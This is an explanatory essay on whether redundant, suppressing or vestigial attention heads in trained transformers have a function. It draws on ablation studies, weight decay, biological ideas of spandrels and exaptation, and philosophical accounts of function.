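# Whether redundant or vestigial attention heads in trained transformers are functional

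## Attention heads, head removal and weight decay

The transformers behind today's large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Their attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A toy model may have two heads, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 144, and the largest models have thousands. Training adjusts all the network's weights together, in small steps that improve its predictions. Nobody assigns the heads their jobs, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does.

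The resulting division of labour often looks wasteful. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that researchers switched off BERT's heads one at a time and found that most contributed very little. Other heads seem to duplicate a neighbour, and a few lower the score of the correct answer. Whether heads like these have a function matters for understanding how training shapes a network and for judging how far to trust an explanation of a model that leaves them out.

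### Tokens, the residual stream and the loss

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. The embedding matrix, $W_E$, has a row of numbers for each token, and the computation starts with that row as a vector. In the original 2017 transformer, the vector had 512 entries. Each position in the text has its own vector, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

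The stream itself computes nothing. Components read from it and add their results back, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a shared memory. Attention heads read the streams of other positions, while MLP layers, the other main component, read and write at a single position. Because components only add to the stream, whatever one writes stays there unless a later one cancels it by writing the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this, which frees room in the stream for other information. So a head that writes the negative of what the stream already holds is not obviously a mistake.

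After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. In the simplest case, a model with a single layer of heads and no MLPs, Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes the computation as a sum:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_{\text{embed}} + x_{\text{pos}} + \sum_h \text{out}_h\Big)\, W_U$$

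The term $x_{\text{embed}}$ is the token's embedding, $x_{\text{pos}}$ is a vector that marks its position, and $\text{out}_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds. Multiplying out the bracket shows each head's separate contribution to every logit. One head may add 3 to a word's logit while another subtracts 1, and the output shows only their total, 2.

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. During training, the loss measures how well these probabilities fit the actual next token. It is usually cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many predictions. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Accuracy is coarser,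 since it counts only how often the correct token has the highest logit.

Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales a stream vector before a component reads it. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

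$$\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The heads' contributions are not fully independent, because layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$ that depends on everything in the residual stream. Removing one head therefore slightly changes how much the others count. Ferrando and colleagues note that layer normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights if $\sigma$ is treated as a constant, and Elhage and colleagues omit it from their equations for much the same reason.

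### One attention head, step by step

A good prediction for the next word in "After Ann and Bob had lunch, Bob gave the bill to" is "Ann". To make it, the model has to bring information about the names forward to the last position. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains how a head does this with four weight matrices.

The head multiplies the vector at the current position, $x_i$, by the matrix $W_Q$, which gives a query. It multiplies the vector at each position up to and including the current one, $x_j$, by $W_K$, which gives a key for each. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well the two match, and dividing it by the square root of their length, $\sqrt{d_k}$, keeps the numbers in a manageable range:

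$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A softmax over these scores yields the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The third matrix, $W_V$, turns each $x_j$ into a value, the content that the head can pass on. The head adds up the values in proportion to their attention weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the total back to the width of the residual stream:

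$$\text{out}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V\Big) W_O$$

Queries, keys and values are short vectors. In the 2017 transformer, each had 64 entries, compared with 512 in the stream, and each layer had eight heads in parallel. A head therefore reads from and writes to only a narrow slice of the stream, and two heads can easily use separate slices.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute must still attend to some token. It can output almost nothing by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

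### The QK and OV circuits

The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product, and the same is true of the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues used this fact to split a head into two parts. The QK circuit sets where the head attends, and the OV circuit sets what it writes about the tokens it attends to. Attaching the embedding and unembedding matrices turns each part into a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, write the two tables as

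$$\text{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T \qquad\qquad \text{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

The entry in row *a* and column *b* of the QK table is the score, before scaling, that token *b* receives when the current token is *a*. In the OV table, the same entry is the amount that the head adds to the logit of *b* if all its attention goes to *a*. (Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns, so in their formulas the same matrices run in the opposite order.)

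We can study the two tables separately because, for any fixed set of attention weights, the head's output is a linear function of the tokens it reads. If we ran the model once to record where each head attends, then ran it again with those patterns frozen, the heads in the second run would only multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add the results.

The tables describe a head exactly only in the first layer, and only with position and layer normalisation set aside, because deeper in the network the stream also holds what earlier components wrote. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They can do so only because a head in an earlier layer has already marked each position with the token before it, which a QK table computed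 from the embeddings alone would not show. A single head's weights can mislead even in a one-layer model, where, Elhage and colleagues warn, one head may have a weight of zero merely because another head attends to the same token and does the same work.

### A copying head and a suppressing head

Each diagonal entry of the OV table is the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit. If the diagonal is positive, attending to a token makes the model more likely to output it, and the head is called a copying head. Copying is common. In one small one-layer language model, Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 heads as copying heads. Their measure used the eigenvalues of the OV table, whose sum equals the sum of the diagonal. They did not regard it as proof, since a head can copy on average and still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to. A head with a negative diagonal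 makes the tokens it attends to less likely.

An example with a vocabulary of three names, Ann, Bob and Cy, shows how the two types of head combine. The right answer is Ann. The copying head's OV table has 4 in every diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. The head puts 0.9 of its attention on Ann and 0.1 on Bob, so it adds 3.6 to Ann's logit and 0.4 to Bob's. The suppressing head's OV table has −1 in every diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, and the head's effect depends on where it attends.

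| Heads at work | Logits of Ann, Bob, Cy | Probability of Ann | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head alone | 3.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.936 | 0.066 |
| With a suppressing head that puts 0.9 on Bob, 0.1 on Ann | 3.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.954 | 0.047 |
| With a suppressing head that puts 0.9 on Ann, 0.1 on Bob | 2.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.864 | 0.147 |

Ann has the highest logit in every row, so accuracy is always perfect. But the loss falls when the suppressing head attends mostly to the wrong name and more than doubles when it attends mostly to the right one. A negative diagonal alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a head helps.

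A trained model can also use subtraction to get the right answer. Adhikari trained very small transformers, with a vocabulary of six names and two marker tokens, on a simplified version of the lunch example. The input contains one name once and another name twice, and the model must output the name that occurs once. With one head, the model failed. Each name raised its own logit and slightly lowered those of the others, but the head attended about equally to both names, so each ended up with a probability of about one half. With two heads, and no more parameters in total, the model got every case right. One head promoted both names. The other head's output was close to the right name minus the wrong one, so adding the two outputs roughly cancelled the wrong name. This second head also promoted the right name somewhat, so it was not a pure suppressor.

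### Removing heads, shrinking weights

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. It gives more direct evidence than inspecting the weights. But Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same work, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, in addition to the update that reduces the loss. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Updates from the loss offset the shrinkage of weights that help to lower it, while other weights drift towards zero. A head that contributes nothing should therefore fade, so if a head is still there at the end of a long training run, that is some evidence that it does something.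 The evidence is weak when training is short or the decay is slow. For example, if decay removes one part in 100,000 of a weight at each step, 37 per cent of an unused weight remains after 100,000 steps.

Urdshals and Urdshals trained a one-layer, two-head transformer with weight decay to sort lists of ten numbers. On lists whose neighbouring numbers lay close together, one head copied numbers across the whole range, and the other, a suppressing head, developed a negative diagonal across the same range. When they replaced the suppressing head's output with its average over the dataset, the model sorted as accurately as before, but its loss rose slightly. The two heads had similar QK circuits, which makes this case odder than the helpful one in the table, where the suppressing head attends mostly to the wrong answer. If the two heads had identical attention and the suppressing head had nothing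 off its diagonal, it would make the model less confident. Instead it made the model more confident, so the gain must come from something that can't be read from the sign of the diagonal.

Such a head might be one of four things. It may be a by-product of something else that training favoured. It may be left over from an earlier stage, when it copied part of the number range and was more useful. It may be a faulty backup that can take over some of the copying head's work but does it badly. Or it may be a working mechanism that makes a small correction to the copying head. Urdshals and Urdshals prefer this last reading because the loss is lower with the head than without it.

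## What it means to call a head functional

Urdshals and Urdshals take the lower loss as evidence that their suppressing head does a job. Whether they are right depends partly on what it is for a head to have a job. "Functional" can stand for any of four claims:

- the head changes the model's output
- the loss is lower with the head than without it
- training kept the head because it lowered the loss
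- the head would do useful work if another component failed

### How the four claims come apart

A component can change the output and only do harm. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an article by Anthropic's interpretability researchers in Transformer Circuits Thread, gives an example from a one-layer model. When the model reads the token "IN", as in ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest weight on the direct path from that token to the logits raises the score of "utions". In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight alters a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers attribute this to compression, since the model passes a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens through a stream of only 256 numbers, and learning useful connections also creates useless ones. This example is a single weight, but a whole head could fail in the same way.

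A head can also lower the loss without training having kept it for that reason. For example, a head in a model trained only on English might lower the loss on Dutch, but training can't have kept it for that, because the training loss never included Dutch. Conversely, training may have kept a head because it lowered the loss on the training text, even though it raises the loss on the text a researcher tests it with.

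When heads are redundant, what a head contributes now can differ from what it would contribute if another head failed. If the model in the Ann, Bob and Cy example had two copies of the copying head, its loss would be 0.002 with both, 0.066 with one, and 1.10 with neither, which is the loss from guessing at random among the three names. Removing one copy would raise the loss by about 0.06. Removing the other afterwards would raise it by 1.03, about sixteen times as much, although that head behaves exactly as it did before. A head might even write nothing until another head is gone, in which case only the last of the four claims would be true of it.

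Each claim about a head's function also needs to specify the inputs it covers. A separate Transformer Circuits Thread article describes a head that helps work out the width of a line by counting the characters since the last line break. The same head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Testing it on only one of these would give a poor idea of what it does.

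### Spandrels and exaptations

Biologists argued over the same ambiguity decades earlier, and interpretability researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) opens with the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. The arches leave tapering triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. These spaces would be there even without decoration, though mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the building was planned around them. In biology, a spandrel is a feature that exists as a by-product of something else, rather than because selection favoured what it does. Gould later insisted, in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, that the word describes a feature's origin, whatever use the feature acquires afterwards.

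Softmax makes even an idle attention head attend to something, much as setting a dome on arches leaves spandrels to fill. But training may well have favoured the token the head settles on, just as artists chose what to put in the spandrels.

Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists for splitting an organism into traits and finding a use for each. When one story about a trait's use fails, they complained, biologists supply another instead of asking whether the trait has a use at all. They also thought biologists accepted such stories too easily. In one of their examples, Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the dummy less each time, and Barash concluded that males guard against rivals most fiercely when a rival could still father their young. But the males may have just got used to the dummy.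 Barash could have tested this by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't.

They also argued that the parts of an organism develop together, so one part can change because selection favoured a change in another. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny forelimbs, perhaps to help it get up from the ground. But its ancestors had longer forelimbs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of the head and hind legs growing. Finding a use for the small forelimbs would not explain why they became small.

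Both arguments carry over to heads. Training adjusts weights, and a weight that helps in one way may also produce an odd feature that has no use. The sorting model offers a mild case of one functional explanation replacing another. One hypothesis was that suppressing heads in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, reduce overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals found that suppression in their model increased confidence, and suggested that such heads calibrate confidence more broadly, lowering it where accuracy is low and raising it where accuracy is high. That may be right, but this explanation fits either result, so it needs independent support.

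An obvious objection to Gould and Lewontin is that no serious biologist thinks everything is an adaptation. They anticipated this and answered that biologists admit the alternatives in principle but hardly ever consider them in practice. Queller (1995) sided with the critics, calling the paper a polemic and judging that Maynard Smith, Mayr and Williams had dealt with its arguments effectively. There is also a practical reason to start by looking for a function. An experiment can refute the claim that a head lowers the loss on repeated names, whereas the claim that a head does nothing usually means only that nobody has found a function yet. This doesn't justify assuming that a head has a function after the search has failed.

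Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, introduced the term "exaptation" for a feature that arose for some other use, or for none, and became helpful later. They call its later use an effect. An adaptation is a feature that selection built for its present use, and they call that use its function. On one common account, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm and only later helped birds to fly. Selection then reshaped feathers for flight, and Gould and Vrba call such changes secondary adaptations.

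Gould and Vrba quote the biologist Walter Bock, who held that features which were not adaptive "would be eliminated by selection and would disappear". The argument that weight decay would have removed a useless head has the same form and the same weaknesses. Weight decay may act too slowly to have removed the head, or the head may depend on weights that also do something useful.

Some biologists had proposed that repeated DNA exists because evolution can later turn the spare gene copies into something new. Gould and Vrba agreed that the copies may have been vital to later evolution, but pointed out that a future use cannot cause a thing to exist now. Likewise, a backup head's usefulness after an ablation that never happens in training can't explain why the head exists. If training favoured the head as a backup, taking over must sometimes have lowered the loss during training. Dropout, which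 switches off random parts of the network at each training step, can create such occasions.

*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, objects that a change of function needs no separate term. Biologists can call penguins' wings adaptations for swimming without confusion, even though they are modified from wings that were used for flight. The objection has some force for neural networks, where every useful structure started out as random numbers. But the distinction behind the term still applies, because what first produced a head can differ from what keeps it there now.

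### Two accounts of function

Philosophers disagree about whether a thing's function depends on its history. Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions" argued that it does, defining a thing's function as, roughly, whatever it does that explains why it is there. The heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but it is there because it pumps. Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged that much of the work of the following twenty years had in effect refined Wright's idea. In the best-known refinement, the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. On this account, calling a head functional means claiming that training kept it because of its effect on the loss.

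Two years after Wright, Cummins, in *Functional analysis*, tied function to how a system works now. We explain an assembly line's ability to make a product by breaking it down into simpler abilities of the workers and machines and showing how these combine. Relative to an analysis of this kind, a part of a system has the function of doing *F* if it can do *F* and the analysis succeeds partly by appealing to that ability. Cummins argued that pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling flight if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive. Likewise, a head that copies numbers has a function in sorting, whatever its history, if its copying is part of a good explanation of how the model sorts.

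Cummins also objected that evolution does not support the historical view, because mutations arise regardless of their effects and selection then only weeds out some of the resulting organisms. This objection has much less force against a historical account of heads. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how that weight affects the loss, so what a head does affects how it changes during training.

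Cummins's account is permissive, since it can count a head that reliably promotes a wrong answer as functional because the head helps explain the model's mistakes. He replied to similar worries that talk of functions is worthwhile to the extent that simple parts combine in a complex way to produce something more sophisticated, which makes function a matter of degree. Wright's account is stricter, but applying it requires knowing how the head came about. It does make malfunction easy to understand, because a device can have a proper function that it is unable to perform, as Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses. Cummins's definition requires a thing to be capable of performing its function, and philosophers dispute how far this allows a broken part to have one.

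### Saphra's case against finished models

Most interpretability research examines models after training has ended. Naomi Saphra, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that this can lead researchers to infer the wrong function. The prinia is an African bird whose eggs carry markings unique to each female. The markings help her tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. European scientists thought the markings were camouflage until later evidence revealed this function, which the scientists could not have determined from the eggs alone.

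Saphra describes several ways to misread a finished model. A structure that looks important may be a spandrel, a by-product of other features. Another may seem unimportant now but have been essential during training, as webbing for gliding might have to come before wings. And a vestigial head may no longer serve its function, yet removing it may still do damage because other parts of the network have become entangled with it.

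Entanglement is the most troublesome of these because it can make even ablation results misleading. Suppose an old head still adds 2 to the logit of the right name, and a later component has learned to subtract 2, so the two cancel. If a researcher removes only the head, the subtraction remains and the loss goes up, which makes the head look useful even though removing both would change nothing.

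Saphra proposes collecting evidence from training as well. Her test case is a group of heads in BERT-like models that follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Earlier researchers had found these heads and shown that removing them did more damage than removing others. Yet across 25 models trained from different random starting points, Saphra and her colleagues saw no significant correlation between how closely the heads tracked grammar and how well the models performed. The evidence from training was clearer. About 20,000 steps in, grammatical attention appeared abruptly and the loss dropped, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. When the researchers suppressed this attention during training, the model's grammar stayed poor throughout.

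In Saphra's own example, the training history supported a function that a comparison of finished models had missed. This shows that evidence from a finished model can mislead, but not how often it does. The problem matters most when we ask why a head exists. Ablation is still the direct test of whether a head lowers the loss today, as long as we remember that the head may be entangled with another part of the model.

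### Four readings of a puzzling head

With these distinctions, we can say exactly what each explanation of an apparently useless or harmful head requires.

A head, or a feature of it such as a negative diagonal, is a spandrel if it arose as a by-product of something else that training favoured, and its own effect on the loss played no part in forming or keeping it. Anyone who calls a head or feature a spandrel should be able to name what training favoured instead. Transformer Circuits Thread does this for harmful weights, which it traces to compression, and Saphra raises spandrels as a general possibility. No published author seems to argue that a whole suppressing head is a spandrel.

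A vestigial head helped at an earlier stage of training and no longer does. Showing this requires evidence of both, along with a reason why the weights are still there, such as slow decay or entanglement. Saphra describes how grammatical heads could become vestigial, but as a hypothetical. No published author seems to consider the suppressing head in the sorting model vestigial.

A malfunctioning backup is a head that training favoured for taking over another head's work, but that does so badly when needed. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues define backup heads as heads that respond to the ablation of another head by imitating what it did. Their definition does not require that training favoured the head for this. A head that takes over half of the lost work therefore counts as a backup, but it is malfunctioning only if training favoured it for taking over. That claim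 about training is hard to defend for a model trained without dropout, and no published author seems to defend it for a suppressing head.

A head is a working mechanism if it lowers the loss through an effect we can specify and persists because of that benefit. Urdshals and Urdshals view their suppressing head this way, and McDougall and colleagues take the same view of similar heads in GPT-2 Small.

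The readings lead to different predictions:

| Reading | Removing the head after training | Training history | Training without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spandrel | Loss stays the same or falls, unless other parts have come to depend on the feature | The feature appears along with its cause and brings no gain of its own | It persists if its cause does, and disappears if decay was the cause |
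| Vestigial head | Little change, unless other parts are entangled with it | The head's contribution rises and then falls, while its weights linger | It lingers for longer |
| Malfunctioning backup | Little change by itself, but a clear cost if the main head is gone too | Taking over lowers the loss at times when the main head's work is missing | It survives more easily, since nothing shrinks an idle head |
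| Working mechanism | Loss rises, even if accuracy stays the same | Loss falls as the mechanism forms, and its weights settle at a steady size | It still forms, perhaps less cleanly |

If removing a head raises the loss, the head could be a working mechanism or a leftover that is entangled with the rest of the network. The predictions about weight decay distinguish these explanations even less well, because weight decay can shape a useful head as well as remove a useless one.

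Comparing separate training runs gives only limited evidence of whether a head is functional. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that weight decay makes heads considerably more alike across models trained from different random starting points, as we would expect if decay removes accidents of the starting point. But a head that recurs may still be a spandrel, because a by-product of the architecture would also appear in every run. In deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more to the model than other heads in the same layer, so failing to recur doesn't show that a head is useless.

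### A leftover head with a new use

The readings are hardest to tell apart when a head loses one role and gains another. For example, two heads might each copy part of a range of numbers until one gradually takes over the other's share and weight decay shrinks the superfluous head. Before disappearing, that head might start to lower the loss slightly in a new way, which training then reinforces. Urdshals and Urdshals give roughly this account of their suppressing head. An earlier forum post on their experiments, *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, reports that a single head can learn to sort with 100 per cent accuracy, so sorting correctly does not require a second head.

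A head that loses its original function is vestigial only until it helps the model again, even if it helps in a different way. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the new use starts as an exaptation, and the changes that training then makes to strengthen it are secondary adaptations. If the new benefit is what keeps weight decay from shrinking the head's weights, the head is a working mechanism, however small the benefit. Its origin as a leftover may still explain why such an unnecessary head has any function at all.

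One way to check is to see whether the small head's weights level off, which happens only if something in the loss supports the head. Even then, the copying head has trained alongside the small one and may have come to depend on it. Removing the small head would then raise the loss even if a model trained with only one head from the start would do just as well. Training such a model on the same lists and comparing the losses would show whether having a second head lowers the loss.

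## Tests of what a head contributes

Training a one-headed model for comparison is easy when the task is sorting ten numbers. For a large language model, it would mean repeating the whole training run, so researchers usually ablate the head in the trained model instead. They must choose what replaces the head's output, and this choice can change the measured damage severalfold.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

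A hypothetical head writes 5 when the text is English and 7 when it is French. A real head writes a vector, but one number is enough here. Half the texts are in each language. The table shows what each of the three common methods substitutes for the head's output $h(x)$ on an input $x$.

| Method | Replacement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of $h(x')$ over many inputs $x'$ | 6 |
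| Resample ablation | $h(x')$ for one other input $x'$, picked at random | 5 or 7 |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all remove the head's information about the language. Zero ablation also removes the constant part of the output, the 6 that the head writes on average, which later components may have come to depend on. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but this head never actually writes a 6, so later components were not trained on that value. Resampling always supplies a realistic value, but half the time it is the value for the wrong language. English text then gets the signal for French, which contradicts what the other heads have written.

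Ablating a component can remove information, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences like the lunch example, where the model has to pick the right name. For the median component, their method did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 per cent as much as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resampling. Since a constant carries no information about the input either, the extra damage from the usual methods must come from spoofing.

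Zero ablation did worst in that comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a stripped-down model must keep more components to perform well when the others are replaced with zeros than when they are replaced with averages.

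Zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros, can even make a useful head look harmful. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, where only the final normalisation could respond to the change. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been pushing that logit up. Removing the head's output shortened the residual stream vector, so normalisation divided by a smaller number and amplified everything that was left.

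Resampling is noisy because the result depends on which other input is chosen. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, averaged over 15 replacement prompts for this reason.

Urdshals and Urdshals used mean ablation on their suppressing head, so the small rise in loss they saw reflects the part of the head's output that varies from list to list, plus any spoofing by the average. Their test would not have detected a useful constant in the head's output.

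Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model. This measures how much ablation changes the predictions, but not whether it makes them better or worse. To find out whether a head helps, we need to compare the two models' loss on the correct tokens.

### Total effect and direct effect

When a researcher ablates a head, later components receive a different input and may change their own outputs. McGrath and colleagues separate these knock-on changes from the head's own contribution using notation from causal inference. Let $Y(x)$ be the output of interest on input $x$, such as the logit of the correct token, and let $\tilde h$ be the value that replaces the head's output $H$. The total effect of the ablation is

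$$\text{TE} = Y(x \mid \text{do}(H=\tilde h)) - Y(x)$$

where "do" marks a value that the researcher sets by hand. For the direct effect, the researcher also holds all later components, $M$, at the outputs $m(x)$ they had in the normal run:

$$\text{DE} = Y(x \mid \text{do}(H=\tilde h,\; M=m(x))) - Y(x)$$

With the normalisation scale fixed, a head's direct contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of the head's output with that token's column of the unembedding matrix. Zero ablation removes exactly this contribution.

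A head's direct and total effects often differ. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because self-repair makes up the other 0.3. Early in a network, the total effect tends to be the larger one. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they influence the output through later layers.

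A head with a large direct effect can have a total effect of zero for two different reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit. In erasure, a later component always subtracts whatever the head adds, so the logit is 0 with or without the head. In self-repair, the later component adds 3 only when the head is missing, so the logit is 3 either way, and the head supplies all of it when present. Ablating the head leaves the logit unchanged in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to look at what the later component does in the normal run.

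### Removing two heads together

Single ablations also miss redundancy. Here are invented losses for a model with two heads, A and B:

| Heads removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| A | 3.01 |
| B | 3.01 |
| A and B | 3.40 |

If the two costs simply added up, removing both heads would give a loss of 3.02. The interaction is the amount by which the real loss differs from this:

$$I = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B + L_0 = 3.40 - 3.01 - 3.01 + 3.00 = 0.38$$

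Removing A costs 0.01 while B is present and 0.39 once B is gone, so the heads are redundant.

Two heads can have a positive interaction even if neither responds to the other's removal. The identical copying heads in the Ann, Bob and Cy example have an interaction of 0.97, although each writes the same output whether or not the other is ablated, and their contributions to the logits simply add. The interaction arises because the loss hardly changes once the right answer is nearly certain, so removing one head raises the loss only slightly, while removing the second raises it much more. Measured on the logits, the interaction would be zero. We can test whether head B is a backup for head A by checking whether B's direct effect grows when A is ablated, but this would not show whether training favoured B because it takes over for A.

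The interaction can also be negative. If a later component has learned to cancel a leftover head, removing either might raise the loss from 3.00 to 3.10, while removing both leaves it at 3.00, for an interaction of −0.20. Two heads that only work together also have a negative interaction, but the loss stays high when both are removed. Joint ablation is therefore a good check for entanglement, provided we also look at the loss with both removed.

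*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such combinations as logic gates. In an OR gate either component is enough, in an AND gate both are necessary, and in an ADDER gate each contributes its share. The paper shows that damaging a normal run piece by piece finds AND gates but misses parts of OR gates, while restoring pieces of a fully damaged run finds OR gates but misses parts of AND gates. In the invented example, restoring A to a model that lacks both heads would cut the loss from 3.40 to 3.01, revealing a contribution that the single ablation had hidden. When Chen and colleagues combined the two procedures on language models, the OR gates they found typically linked backup paths for the same function.

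Restoring components also takes much less computation than testing every combination. BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and if three heads can each do the same job alone, ablating every pair would not reveal their contribution.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In an article on interference weights in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic scores pieces of a model much smaller than a head. These pieces, called virtual weights, are entries in the tables produced by multiplying a model's matrices together, such as the QK and OV tables. The article's one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights.

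A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the amounts that the weight adds to each logit, and $p$ holds the model's output probabilities, which weight the tokens when we take the variance. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is ablated:

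$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss without } w - \text{loss with } w\big]$$

A positive value means the weight helps, and a negative value means it does harm.

For a weight that adds $a_j$ to a single logit, effectiveness is the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_j(1-p_j)\,a_j^2$. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.001 gives an effectiveness of about 0.002, while adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.4 gives 0.03, fifteen times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token to which the rest of the model already assigns a very low probability.

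The connection from "IN" to "utions" is large, but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from the same token, and its helpfulness is negative. Ranking the connections by effectiveness instead of size moves "E", the correct ending of ACETYLCHOLINE, up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

The article defines interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful as a result of compression. Most virtual weights mattered little. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07, whereas training had lowered it by 4.9 nats from random guessing. Some of the removed weights were still useful, since nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness, though often a tiny amount.

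Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each group of weights, the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense because training puts strong pressure on a weight that often moves the output in the wrong direction, and little on one that hardly ever matters.

### From single weights to whole heads

We can apply both measures to a whole head by ablating it. Its effectiveness is how much the output probabilities change, which is better to calculate exactly because the formula above is accurate only for small changes. Its helpfulness is the change in loss. Using both measures, we can distinguish an inactive head, which scores near zero on each, from a head that changes many predictions but does as much harm as good.

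A head's score combines its helpful and harmful effects into one net figure. In a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, one head's OV table has nearly 17 million entries, and a helpful head can contain many harmful ones. When the net effect is small, its sign is hard to determine. A single weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, so the Anthropic researchers averaged over as many as a billion tokens. The small loss difference for the suppressing head in the sorting model needs similar averaging, although short lists of numbers vary far less than text.

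Compression is a good explanation for a harmful connection inside a head, perhaps including a few negative entries on the head's diagonal, but a poor one for a head that does harm overall. A virtual weight is a product of matrices that thousands of other virtual weights share, so training can't remove it without disturbing them. But each head has its own output matrix, and training can weaken the whole head by shrinking that matrix.

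A head's helpfulness also depends on which other heads are active. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to every head in four of Meta's Llama 3 language models. A gate of 1 leaves the head's output unchanged, and a gate of 0 switches it off. They kept each model's weights fixed and adjusted the gates so that the model predicted a task's answers as well as possible, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. They call a head facilitating if its gate stays open under pressure to close, interfering if its gate stays shut under pressure to open, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure.

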